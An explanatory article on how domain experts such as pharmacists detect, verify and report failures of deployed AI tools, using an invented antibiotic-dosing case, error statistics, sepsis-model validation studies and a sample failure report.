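# Domain inspectors and the early reporting of AI failures

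## What does an inspector of an AI application do?

A domain inspector of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is someone who knows a particular application well, examines the system's inputs and outputs in that application, and reports problematic behaviour. Hospitals use such systems to suggest drug doses, welfare offices use them to rank claims, and school districts use them to plan bus routes. The pharmacists, caseworkers and transport staff who work with these systems often know the task far better than they know the software, and they can see that an output is wrong before anyone is hurt. "Inspector" describes their role but is seldom a legal title, and most of them also have another job to do.

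### Six steps in a hospital pharmacy

In an invented case, a hospital buys a tool that suggests antibiotic doses from a patient's age, weight and laboratory results. A pharmacist works out each dose herself and then looks at the tool's suggestion. On Tuesday the tool suggests the standard dose for a man with severe kidney disease. Because his kidneys clear the drug slowly, repeated standard doses would build up in his blood, so she corrects the order. The same thing happens on Wednesday with a woman on another ward and on Thursday with a third patient. By then she has noticed that the tool keeps suggesting the standard dose for patients with severe kidney disease.

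Next, for each patient, she writes down the inputs, the output, the date, the software version, the dose she would have chosen and why. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) notes that patient-safety reports can capture harm but typically have no place for inputs, outputs or the model version. It proposes a review procedure for AI failures, modelled on the meetings in which surgeons go over deaths and complications. Automated monitoring can detect a shift in average performance, but it rarely explains why one patient got the wrong answer.

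Then she has to judge whether the tool is really at fault. For some antibiotics, a full first dose is right even when the kidneys are failing, and only later doses are reduced. Or a colleague might have mistyped a value. She checks the hospital's protocol and the original records and rules out both explanations. It helps that she did her own calculation first, because a clinician who has learned to defer to a tool is a poor check on it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the errors that clinicians and language models share, recommends that clinicians make their own judgment before they see the model's answer, or in parallel with it, and that hospitals treat disagreement as a safety signal.

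The pharmacist could stop after correcting the three orders. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), an analysis of clinicians' feedback on software that drafts consultation notes, warns that physicians may correct errors without reporting them, so a lack of complaints does not show a lack of safety concerns. Instead, she reports the pattern to the hospital's medication safety officer, who forwards it to the company that built the tool. The company's response depends on how it prioritises reports. A checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) sensibly tells companies to give users a way to flag unexpected behaviour and to match each report with the record of what the system did. But it also tells them to rank reports by frequency and business impact, which would place the pharmacist's report too low, because few patients have severe kidney disease but the danger to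 each of them is large.

While the company investigates, the tool keeps producing doses. The pharmacist cannot switch it off, but the head of pharmacy can, and restricts its use by having staff work out doses by hand for patients with severe kidney disease. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* calls for every site to have named people with the power to pause a tool. Where nobody has that power, the result is what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

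The company finds the cause. The hospital's laboratory had renamed the data field for kidney function, and the software fills in a normal value when the field is empty. The company releases an update, and the pharmacist checks it by rerunning her three cases and adding some patients with healthy kidneys, whose doses should not have changed. In *FeedbackLogs*, Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) propose a written record for this stage that lists who gave the feedback, which update the developers chose and why, and how the update affected the model's performance metrics. The format only partly fits her case, because each record begins with a developer's request for feedback and nobody asked the pharmacist for hers. An average metric can also improve while the doses for a small group of patients stay wrong.

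### Terms for the people and the failures

The pharmacist had application-specific knowledge, which means she knew the task, its rules and its setting well enough to judge whether an output was right, without knowing how the model works inside. She knew how kidneys handle the drug and what the hospital's protocol required, but she never learned what kind of model the tool contained. The company is the developer, the organisation that builds the system and can change it. The hospital is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. An authority is a public body, such as a medical device regulator, with the power to investigate, restrict or recall the system. So far, none of the three has heard of the problem.

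A malfunction is a failure of the system to perform as intended in its application. The company sold the tool as one that adjusts for kidney function, so its failure to adjust the standard dose was a malfunction. If the manual had excluded kidney patients, the mistake would have been the hospital's use of the tool, though the patients would have been in just as much danger. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The tool became a hazard on the day the laboratory renamed the field, even if the hospital had no kidney patients that day. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if circumstances had been slightly different, and each of the three corrected orders was a near miss. If a nurse had given the standard dose for a week and damaged the patient's hearing, that would have been an incident.

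Organisations differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, so the pharmacist's three orders would qualify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires that the event lead to harm, so they would not. The OECD's definition is more convenient here because it keeps "near miss" distinct from "incident". The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", for the events that trigger its reporting duty. The paper also lists as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, as when one renamed field led to wrong suggestions for three patients. It found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with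 AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

### Inspectors, auditors, red-teamers and users

Several other people look for faults in AI systems, and their work borders on the pharmacist's.

| Role | Main knowledge | Usual occasion | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain inspector | The task and its setting | Daily work with the system | Sees that the dose is wrong for this patient |
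| Auditor | Standards, data and how algorithms behave | A planned review | Compares error rates between groups of patients |
| Red-teamer | Ways to make a system fail | Deliberate attacks, often before release | Enters extreme or contradictory laboratory values |
| Ordinary user | Own experience of the system | Whenever something seems off | Finds the suggestion odd but cannot say what the dose should be |
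| Official inspector | The rules, and practice at many sites | A visit or a complaint | Demands the records or orders a halt |

One person can hold several of these roles. The pharmacist is also a user of the tool, and if she tests it with imaginary patients, she is doing a red-teamer's work. An official inspector with a pharmacy degree could also have spotted the wrong dose if they had visited at the right time.

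Inspectors are hardest to distinguish from ordinary users. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reviews cases in which everyday users of search engines, rating sites and translation systems exposed harmful behaviour that expert auditors had failed to detect. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) attributes such discoveries to users' lived experience and their knowledge of the situations in which they use a system. Both papers rely on cases where users succeeded, so they show that users can find such failures but not how often they do. The expertise needed also depends on the kind of failure. A member of a minority may recognise an insulting search result at once, without training, but seeing that a dose is too high for a given level of kidney function takes a professional, or at least someone with a dosing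 table.

Researchers who study how to explain AI decisions have already classified the people around an AI system, mainly to work out who needs which explanation. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles: the creators of a system, the operators who give it inputs and receive its outputs, the executors who make decisions with it, the people those decisions affect, the people whose data trained it, and the examiners who audit or investigate it. In its medical example, the clinicians are operators and executors, and the examiner is a professional body such as the UK's General Medical Council. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) likewise treats regulators as the examiners of a bank's loan-scoring system. An examiner need not be a regulator or professional body, though. Tomsett and colleagues let one person hold any combination of roles,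 and in their courtroom example a defendant's lawyers become examiners when they scrutinise a decision on appeal. By the same logic, the pharmacist became an examiner when she started taking notes. Tomsett and colleagues add that examiners may want to rerun old cases with altered inputs, which works only if the system still responds as it did at the time. Her notes are an easy safeguard against an update that changes the answer.

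Other schemes sort people by what they know. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes the domain expert as someone who is expert in the application but knows little about AI. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, divide knowledge more finely into formal (textbook theory), instrumental (how to apply it) and personal (experience that is hard to write down). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider surroundings. The pharmacist has all three kinds for the subject matter and almost none for machine learning. That combination suits her to finding errors, and Suresh and colleagues object to earlier schemes that treat debugging as a need of developers alone.

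*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the grid to four groups and lists what each wants from insight into a system. Auditors want to verify that the system complies with the law, while domain experts want to learn from it, trust it and act on its output. None of the four groups has the task of checking whether the output is right by the standards of the domain, which is the inspector's whole job.

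Gaube and colleagues come closer to describing an inspector's work. They divide oversight into a real-time layer, where a radiologist corrects the report on one patient; a systemic layer, where developers watch for drift over many cases and retrain the model; and a compliance layer, where an officer enforces rules and contracts. The pharmacist works in the first layer when she makes her correction, and her report alerts the people in the other two. Gaube and colleagues insist, though, that oversight requires explicit assignment and training, which many inspectors lack.

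### Why developers miss what inspectors see

Developers test their systems before release, but they can only test for what they expect. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people change how they use a model as they gain experience with it. A tool that passed its tests in March may get requests in September that those tests didn't cover.

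Engineers can also miss local rules. They usually understand the domain well enough to build the system, but *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) cautions that they may lack detailed knowledge of particular features and ideas in that domain. The renamed laboratory field is an example. It existed in one hospital, so testing on another hospital's data would not have revealed it.

The developer's logs show the dose that the tool suggested, but ward staff know whether the pharmacist overrode it and how the patient fared. Barriers between organisations' data often keep developers from learning this, and many developers may not be looking anyway. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after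 release. However, developers can see data from every site at once, while a single pharmacist would probably miss a slow decline spread over fifty hospitals.

Microsoft's records give some idea of how much automated monitoring misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of the company's incidents involving generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with an equal number from its other cloud services. An incident here means a disruption or fault in a service, whether or not anyone came to harm, and all those studied were resolved or mitigated and came from records covering June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and monitors detected the rest. In the other services, people reported 13.7%. For generative AI, the false-alarm rate was 6.6% for human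 reports and 11.0% for monitors. In the other services, it was 4.8% for human reports and 3.8% for monitors.

The 38.3% covers reports from people "such as engineers and customers", so it is not the share that domain experts caught. Chen and colleagues do not separate the two groups or say what the customers knew about the tasks they were using the models for. Most of the failures were also not wrong answers. In a smaller set of severe incidents that the team classified by hand, 49.8% were degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid outputs, which include poor answers and faulty content filters. A user needs no medical knowledge to notice that a service has stopped responding. The invalid outputs are closest to the pharmacist's case, and users often identified and reported those.

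Part of the gap may also have closed since. At the time, 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of software. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers now run several layers of automated checks, including filters that screen inputs and outputs for harmful or forbidden content and slower reviews of the logs. I would not expect such filters to stop a standard antibiotic dose that is wrong for a patient with poor kidney function, because the error is only apparent from the patient's kidney results.

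At Microsoft, engineers resolved human reports on generative AI more slowly than monitors' alerts, and had to pass 14.3% of the reports from one team to another. The alerts often came with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide, which a person filing a report has to add by hand.

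## How well can a domain expert detect a malfunction from inputs and outputs?

The pharmacist recognised a wrong dose because she had already worked out the right one. Inspectors who cannot look inside a model need something to compare its outputs with, and many have less than she did. A caseworker may have only the benefit rules, and a nurse may have to wait to see whether a patient falls ill. Whatever comparison they use, inspectors will miss some failures and object to some correct outputs. A few wrong outputs close together may also be due to chance rather than a malfunction.

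### What to compare an output with

The simplest standard is a fixed rule. A dose must not exceed the protocol's maximum, a benefit payment cannot be negative, and one bus cannot be at two stops at once. A computer can check every output against rules like these, and breaches are hard to dispute. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues collected errors for an experiment by writing scripts that searched a game-playing AI's predictions for events the game's rules forbid, such as a damaged base regaining its health.

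But an output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. The standard antibiotic dose is below the general maximum, so an automatic ceiling would not have stopped the pharmacist's tool from recommending it. Rules also have exceptions, such as the full first dose of some antibiotics, and a rule without them would flag correct outputs as errors.

A later outcome can also show whether an output was right. A sepsis alarm was right if the patient went on to develop sepsis. This standard is closest to what people care about, but the outcome may be the harm that the inspector wanted to prevent. Acting on an output also changes what happens next. If a nurse treats a patient because of an alarm and the patient stays well, the record may look the same as after a false alarm. Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a bank that turns down a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have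 repaid it. A good outcome also does not prove that the output was right, because many patients would survive a week on too high a dose.

An inspector who has neither a rule nor an outcome to check against can ask a second expert. Khanna and colleagues point out that many decisions have no objective right answer, because several courses of action may turn out well and only the person on the spot knows the circumstances. The second expert's opinion is then the best available standard, but experts disagree, and two who trained in the same hospital may have the same blind spot. The second expert should also see the inputs before the tool's answer, because seeing the answer first may lead them to repeat it.

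Finally, the inspector can change an input that should not affect the dose, such as the patient's surname or bed number, and run the case again. If the dose changes, something is wrong, even if nobody knows what the dose should be. Systems that generate text can give different answers to identical inputs, so it helps to repeat the unchanged case a few times first. Even then, the test can miss a system that is consistently wrong. The pharmacist's tool would have passed, because it suggested the standard dose whatever the surname. She would have learned more by changing the kidney result, which should affect the dose, but only if she changed it in the laboratory's records. Typing a value directly into the tool would have bypassed the renamed field, and the tool would have suggested the right dose.

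Companies already combine these standards when they build models. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that model builders often write test cases with "model breakers", including doctors and business analysts, who know what a model should do in a given case. The builders also look for edge cases, where the model is unsure or might behave unexpectedly. Hong and colleagues note that such testing is limited in scope and completeness. An inspector who keeps a similar set of cases can rerun them after every update.

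### Telling a pattern from chance

Suppose a developer states that its tool is wrong in 2% of cases. The pharmacist checks 100 cases and finds six errors where she expected two. If the developer's figure is right and the cases are independent, the probability of exactly k errors is C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 100. Adding this up for zero to five errors and subtracting the sum from 1 gives the probability of six or more errors, which is about 1.5%. So if 65 hospitals ran this check on a tool with the stated error rate, about one would find six or more errors by luck. Finding four or more errors would be unremarkable, since the probability is about 14%.

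The 1.5% is the probability of a result at least this bad if the stated rate is correct, not the probability that the developer is telling the truth. How much the result should lower her confidence in that rate also depends on what else she knows, such as whether other hospitals have complained.

A record with no failures is weak evidence of reliability unless it covers many cases. If a tool fails in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate after 300 clean cases is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean cases approximates this bound, so ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. The bound is high for small groups of patients. A hospital that treats 30 people with severe kidney disease in a year and finds no errors has shown only that the failure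 rate for them is probably below 10%.

Both calculations are misleading if somebody picked the cases by hand. Suppose the tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, as promised. The pharmacist pulls out the 100 that look most suspicious, and she is skilled enough that 15 of the 20 errors are among them. Her sample has an error rate of 15%, but the tool's is still 2%. A salesperson can make the tool look more reliable than it is by demonstrating 300 routine cases without a failure, which reveals almost nothing about how it handles difficult patients.

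Files of complaints have the same defect. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that detects whether people in photographs are wearing glasses. Many reports might mention clear frames even if the model classifies most people with clear frames correctly, because the reports cover only its mistakes. The frames may not even be the cause, since the people in the misclassified pictures might all have been wearing their glasses low on the nose. To test whether clear frames are the problem, somebody has to collect pictures of people wearing them, including pictures the model classifies correctly.

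Cases may also not be independent. If the pharmacist's 100 doses came from 20 patients with five each, one mistyped weight could account for five errors. Checking in many places also makes it more likely that at least one will show a cluster of errors by chance. If 20 wards each check 100 cases of a tool with a true error rate of 2%, the chance that at least one ward finds six or more errors is about 27%. The remedy is to treat the first finding as a suspicion and test it on new cases, for example by checking every patient with severe kidney disease who arrives in the following month.

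An inspector need not wait for a large sample before reporting, because the statistics are for testing a claim about a rate. If the pharmacist can show that the software fills in a normal kidney value whenever the field is empty, one patient is enough. Cabrera and colleagues say that a single report can be enough to find and fix a bug in ordinary software, whereas a systematic failure in an AI model takes many examples to establish. The fault the pharmacist found had looked like a model failure but was an ordinary software bug.

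### Why most flags can be wrong

An inspector's flag is a hit if the output is wrong and a false alarm if the output is right. How often a flag is correct depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong.

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, an inspector who catches 80% of the failures will flag 80 of the 100 wrong outputs. If she also has a false alarm rate of 5%, she will flag 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Only 80 of her 575 flags, about 14%, would be correct.

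An output that the inspector has flagged is 14 times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random, so her flags are worth reading, even though a developer who investigates them will find nothing wrong in six out of seven and may conclude that she is unreliable. If a colleague with the same hit and false alarm rates reviews the 575 flagged outputs, and the two make mistakes independently, the colleague will confirm 64 of the real failures and about 25 of the false alarms. This second check raises the share of correct flags to about 72% but drops 16 real failures.

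The base rate of errors matters just as much. If a faulty update raises the share of wrong outputs to 10%, the inspector's flags are right 64% of the time, even though her skill has not changed. She can also make her flags right more often by concentrating on patients for whom the tool is more likely to fail.

Few inspectors know their own hit rate, because their reports omit the failures they missed. Measuring it requires another source, such as the cameras on school buses that recorded failures the drivers had not reported. A hospital could also have someone check a random sample of the outputs that nobody flagged.

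### Sensitivity and the threshold for reporting

One inspector may have a higher hit rate than another because they are better at spotting errors or quicker to complain. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these explanations using signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is their tendency to report an error when the evidence seems to point to one. Langer and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective only if people detect errors reliably, so its designers need to know what affects both sensitivity and response bias.

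The standard version of the theory assumes that right and wrong outputs produce two overlapping bell curves of evidence in the inspector's mind. She reports any output whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves and equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold, written c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. For the inspector with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 0.4. If only her threshold moves, her results on the 10,000 outputs change as follows.

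| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 0) | 89% | 11% | about 1,150 | 8% |
| Middle (c = 0.4) | 80% | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| High (c = 1) | 60% | 1% | about 180 | 33% |

A manager who tells staff to report more is asking them to lower their threshold. They will catch more failures but also raise many more false alarms. To catch more failures and raise fewer false alarms, they need to get better at telling failures from normal outputs, which requires better training or better information.

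The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains how to calculate it from the base rate, the sensitivity, and the benefits and harms of each result. In the simplest case, which counts only the harm from mistakes, the inspector should flag an output if the evidence is more than ((1 − p) / p) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the first factor is 99, and the middle threshold in the table is best if a missed failure does about 36 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm in the pharmacy takes a few minutes of double-checking, while a missed overdose can destroy someone's hearing, so a lower threshold may well be justified. The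 consequences for the inspector herself can be quite different, though, especially if she expects blame for the failures she misses.

Accuracy alone does not show an inspector's threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they call an output wrong. Suppose two inspectors each judge 200 outputs, half of them wrong. One catches 95 failures and raises 15 false alarms, while the other catches 85 and raises 5. Both are right 180 times, but the first misses 5 failures and the second misses 15. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this objection to the usual studies of people working with AI, which measure accuracy and how often people agree with the system. These measures cannot show whether a tool's design has changed people's thresholds.

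Langer and colleagues extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose a welfare tool flags more claims for investigation in one district than in another, and a larger share of the claims there really do contain errors. A caseworker who thinks fairness means equal rates of investigation will call this a failure. A colleague who thinks it means equal rates of wrongful investigation may not. Researchers can't count either person's hits and false alarms until someone decides which standard applies.

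Sensitivity also depends on the workplace. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. A nurse who sees the suggested dose but not the kidney result lacks a relevant cue, however much she knows. They also note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. A pharmacist who approves 200 orders from a queue may catch a much smaller share of errors than an equally knowledgeable pharmacist who checks three an hour.

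### Experiments on finding and explaining faults

Khanna and colleagues tested whether a structured review helps people find an AI's errors. They adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised to assess human decisions. In their version, a facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the facilitator explains what was supposed to happen, and the reviewer then describes what happened, why, and what can be learned from it. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

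The 65 participants had all played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, and none had taken a class in AI. They watched an AI lose a custom StarCraft II game in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The game paused twice to show participants a diagram of the moves the AI had considered and the results it predicted. The diagrams contained ten bugs. All of them came from the AI's own errors, but the researchers had exaggerated some because people in a pilot study could hardly ever find them. The researchers used a coin flip to assign 33 people to the structured review and 32 to a simpler procedure. Both groups said what the AI had done and marked problems in the diagram. The review group also had to say why the AI had acted as it did and what they would change, and finish each row of the diagram before moving on. They could also label the problems they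 found.

The review group found 23.3% of the bugs on average, about three times the other group's 8.0%. Real bugs made up 17.9% of the problems the review group reported and 11.6% of those the other group reported. The paper describes people in the review group as almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The review group also took longer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time rather than the questions. Participants did not rate the review as more demanding.

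These are low scores for people who knew this kind of game, even with the review. Sessions lasted two hours, which the researchers think was too short, and nobody told the participants what counted as a bug. The task also differed from an inspector's because the bugs were in the AI's predictions about future moves, which an inspector who sees only inputs and final outputs would not see. But the participants used their knowledge much as an inspector would. One noticed that a base's health was low in one predicted state and full in the next. Others counted troops and found that the numbers were inconsistent.

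People who labelled problems with ideas from the game tended to find more bugs (a correlation of 0.46), as did people whose labels concerned counting (0.50) or the AI's reasoning (0.54). These correlations do not prove that labelling helped, because better reviewers may simply write better labels. Still, a hospital could easily ask its pharmacists to give each problem a short name, such as "kidney dose not reduced", which would make it easier to connect orders that share the same problem.

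Cabrera and colleagues built Deblinder to help developers find patterns in failure reports. It extracts key phrases from the written reports and places phrases with similar meanings close together on a map. A developer can then group reports that seem to share a cause and test the idea by running the model on more cases of the same kind, or by altering a case to see whether the answer changes. In the glasses example, the developer could darken a pair of clear frames and run the model on the picture again.

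Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, wrote 163 reports on the glasses detector and 55 on a model that writes captions for pictures of animals. The researchers showed them only pictures that the models had got wrong, so the experiment tests how well ordinary people can describe a failure but not how well they can notice one. The descriptions were still useful. For example, the reports on captions revealed that the model often described standing dogs as having a frisbee when they had none.

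Ten people with experience in machine learning then used Deblinder to look for patterns in the reports on glasses. Seven of them suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected that something was covering the eyes. One did not realise at first that all the reports concerned misclassified pictures. This mistake is easy to make, and it raises again the problem of hand-picked cases.

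To see whether the patterns were real, the researchers retrained the detector with 673 new pictures, chosen to include clear glasses and covered faces. They compared this version with one retrained with 644 ordinary new pictures of people with and without glasses, and another retrained with 600 more pictures from the original collection. The version with the targeted pictures did best at almost every size of training set, although its lead shrank as the sets grew. So the reports had led the developers to real gaps in the training data. But the researchers measured overall performance, and an inspector would also want to know whether the detector still failed on clear frames.

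The glasses task needs no professional knowledge. In their interviews, Cabrera and colleagues found that failure reports suit tasks where people can understand both the input and the output, and generally will not work for financial data or signal processing. They expect reports to work in more complex fields if domain experts see the outputs, such as radiologists for X-rays, but they did not test this.

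### What hospitals found when they tested a sepsis model

Some failures are too gradual or too scattered for any one clinician to see. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company whose patient-record software many hospitals use, built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff when a patient may be developing it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model against what had happened to patients, using records from a health system that had it.

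The model performed poorly. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct. So for every 100 patients with sepsis, it flagged 33, and it also flagged about 240 patients who did not have it. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

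A nurse on one ward could have noticed the false alarms. She would have had much more trouble noticing that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, because no alarm drew attention to them and the staff might have recognised the sepsis themselves. Finding these misses required comparing all the scores with all the outcomes.

Other hospitals ran similar tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and calculated an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Results varied widely between hospitals, and almost none of the variation was due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the outside tests, so the model was worse than chance in one place and about as good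 as Epic had reported in another. A hospital could not have learned from an average how well the model worked on its own patients.

After these reports, Epic developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These scores are much better than the old one, but the tests covered different hospitals and patients, so the difference is not a precise measure of improvement. Most of the alarms were still false, and the number of alerts remained a burden on staff. This can happen even with a high AUC because when few patients have sepsis, a small false alarm rate among the rest can produce more false alarms than real ones. The study advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients and to silence some of the alerts.

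The way a hospital evaluates the model can also change the conclusion. The model produces new predictions throughout a patient's stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that a patient-level test may use only the highest score from each stay. Such a test counts a high score as a success even if it came too late to be useful. Judging every prediction separately avoids this problem, but predictions for the same patient are not independent, and treating them as separate cases makes an evaluator far too confident in the result.

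### Does expertise protect against over-reliance?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions with too little scrutiny. It can cause an inspector to catch fewer failures, either because she demands more evidence before objecting to an output or because she doesn't look for evidence at all.

One argument for expertise is that only someone who can work out the answer herself can notice that the system's answer differs. The experiment by Khanna and colleagues gives this some support, since participants found bugs by recognising events that the rules of the game forbid. But all the participants knew this kind of game, so the experiment cannot show how much worse a beginner would have done. They were also under no pressure to agree with the AI, because they knew from the start that it was going to lose and the researchers had asked them to look for problems.

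Hong and colleagues cite research by Bussone and others, who found that users of clinical decision-support systems tended to rely on the system's recommendation over their own expertise. They also cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists misused tools that explain models and trusted the results too much, even though they were experts in that kind of system. So expertise does not always prevent people from trusting a system too much, but neither finding shows how much it helps. A fair test would give the same wrong advice to experienced and inexperienced people and compare both groups with how they do without any advice.

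Such a test should also include correct advice, because people can overcorrect and reject advice that is right. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as only a duty to notify, and that they may have an incentive to design systems that encourage overcorrection. The paper suggests that overcorrection may fit the purpose of oversight better than undercorrection, since oversight exists to reduce the risks from AI.

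The value of an expert's flags depends on what happens after them. The inspector who caught 80 failures also objected to 495 outputs that were right. If each objection leads to a second look, these false alarms do little harm. If she replaces each output she flags with her own judgment, she could turn some of those right answers into wrong ones. She would do more harm than good if she got more than about one in six of them wrong, assuming that she corrected all 80 failures and that every mistake was equally serious. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sensibly calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

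Expertise probably helps most when the inspector uses it before she sees the tool's suggestion, as the pharmacist did. Once she has seen the tool's dose, she can easily slip from checking it into looking for reasons it might be right.

### What explanations add

Many tools come with explanations of their outputs, which should make errors easier to find. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, give each input a weight indicating how much it contributed to a particular output. In principle, a pharmacist could see that kidney function had no influence on the dose and conclude that something was wrong.

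Many of the practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed had tried methods for explaining a model's predictions, such as LIME and SHAP, but were generally uneasy about them. One, who worked in finance, found that LIME gave very different results from one run to the next. He considered SHAP more consistent but pointed out that it was still an estimate. Hong and colleagues also cite an earlier study suggesting that making a model more transparent may make people worse at correcting its inaccurate predictions.

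In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, people did better when they had a structured procedure for working through the explanations. Both groups saw the same explanations, but the group without the procedure found only 8% of the bugs. The experiment cannot show how much the explanations themselves add, because every group had them and the bugs were visible only there.

Explanations of the model can also draw attention away from the fault. Hong and colleagues found that problems after release often come from the surrounding software and data, and one interviewee called it "grueling" to work out which side was at fault. The pharmacist's tool might have given a plausible explanation such as "standard dose because kidney function is normal", which accurately describes the model's reasoning and could reassure a busy reader. Seeing the kidney value that the tool had used, next to the laboratory's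 own result and the date of the test, would have helped her more.

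## What must a report contain, and who should receive it?

The company's engineers have to reproduce the dosing tool's failure before they can repair it. They have never seen the pharmacist's hospital, so her report has to tell them how. The report also has to reach people who can protect patients while the engineers work, and those people need different information.

### What a developer needs to reproduce a failure

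An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the product and its version, the access route (how the user reached the product), the input, and the output. The report should also say what output the inspector expected and why. To judge how urgent the repair is, the engineer needs to know how often the failure happens, in what setting, and what harm it could do. The pharmacist might fill in these items as follows. Both the case and the figures are imaginary.

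| Item | The pharmacist's entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Dosing tool, version 4.2.1 (from the "About" screen). Model version: unknown. |
| Access route | Staff open the tool from the electronic patient record, which fills in the patient's details and laboratory results. Nobody typed the values by hand. |
| Input | Patient A: aged 70–79, 80 kg, already on gentamicin. Creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) in the laboratory record: 14 ml/min. Value that reached the tool: unknown. |
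| Output | 80 mg every 8 hours. |
| Expected output and reason | No further dose until a blood test shows that the last one has cleared. The hospital's protocol requires this when clearance is below 20 ml/min. |
| Frequency | 3 wrong suggestions in 44 orders, 3–5 March 2026. These were the only 3 patients with severe kidney disease. |
| Setting | Two adult wards. A pharmacist checks every order on weekdays. At weekends a nurse may give a dose before anyone checks it. |
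| Possible harm | Permanent hearing loss or further kidney damage after repeated doses. No patient has received a wrong dose. |
| Suspected cause | Unknown. The suggestions would be right for a patient with normal kidneys. |
| Action so far | Staff now work out these doses by hand. The medication safety officer knows. Nobody has told the public. |

Without the line about the access route, the tool might not get fixed. The company's engineers will probably start by typing patient A's values into their own copy, and they will get the right dose because typing bypasses the renamed field. They might then conclude that the pharmacist had made a mistake. The input line similarly helps by distinguishing the kidney value in the laboratory record, which she can see, from the value that reached the tool, which she can't.

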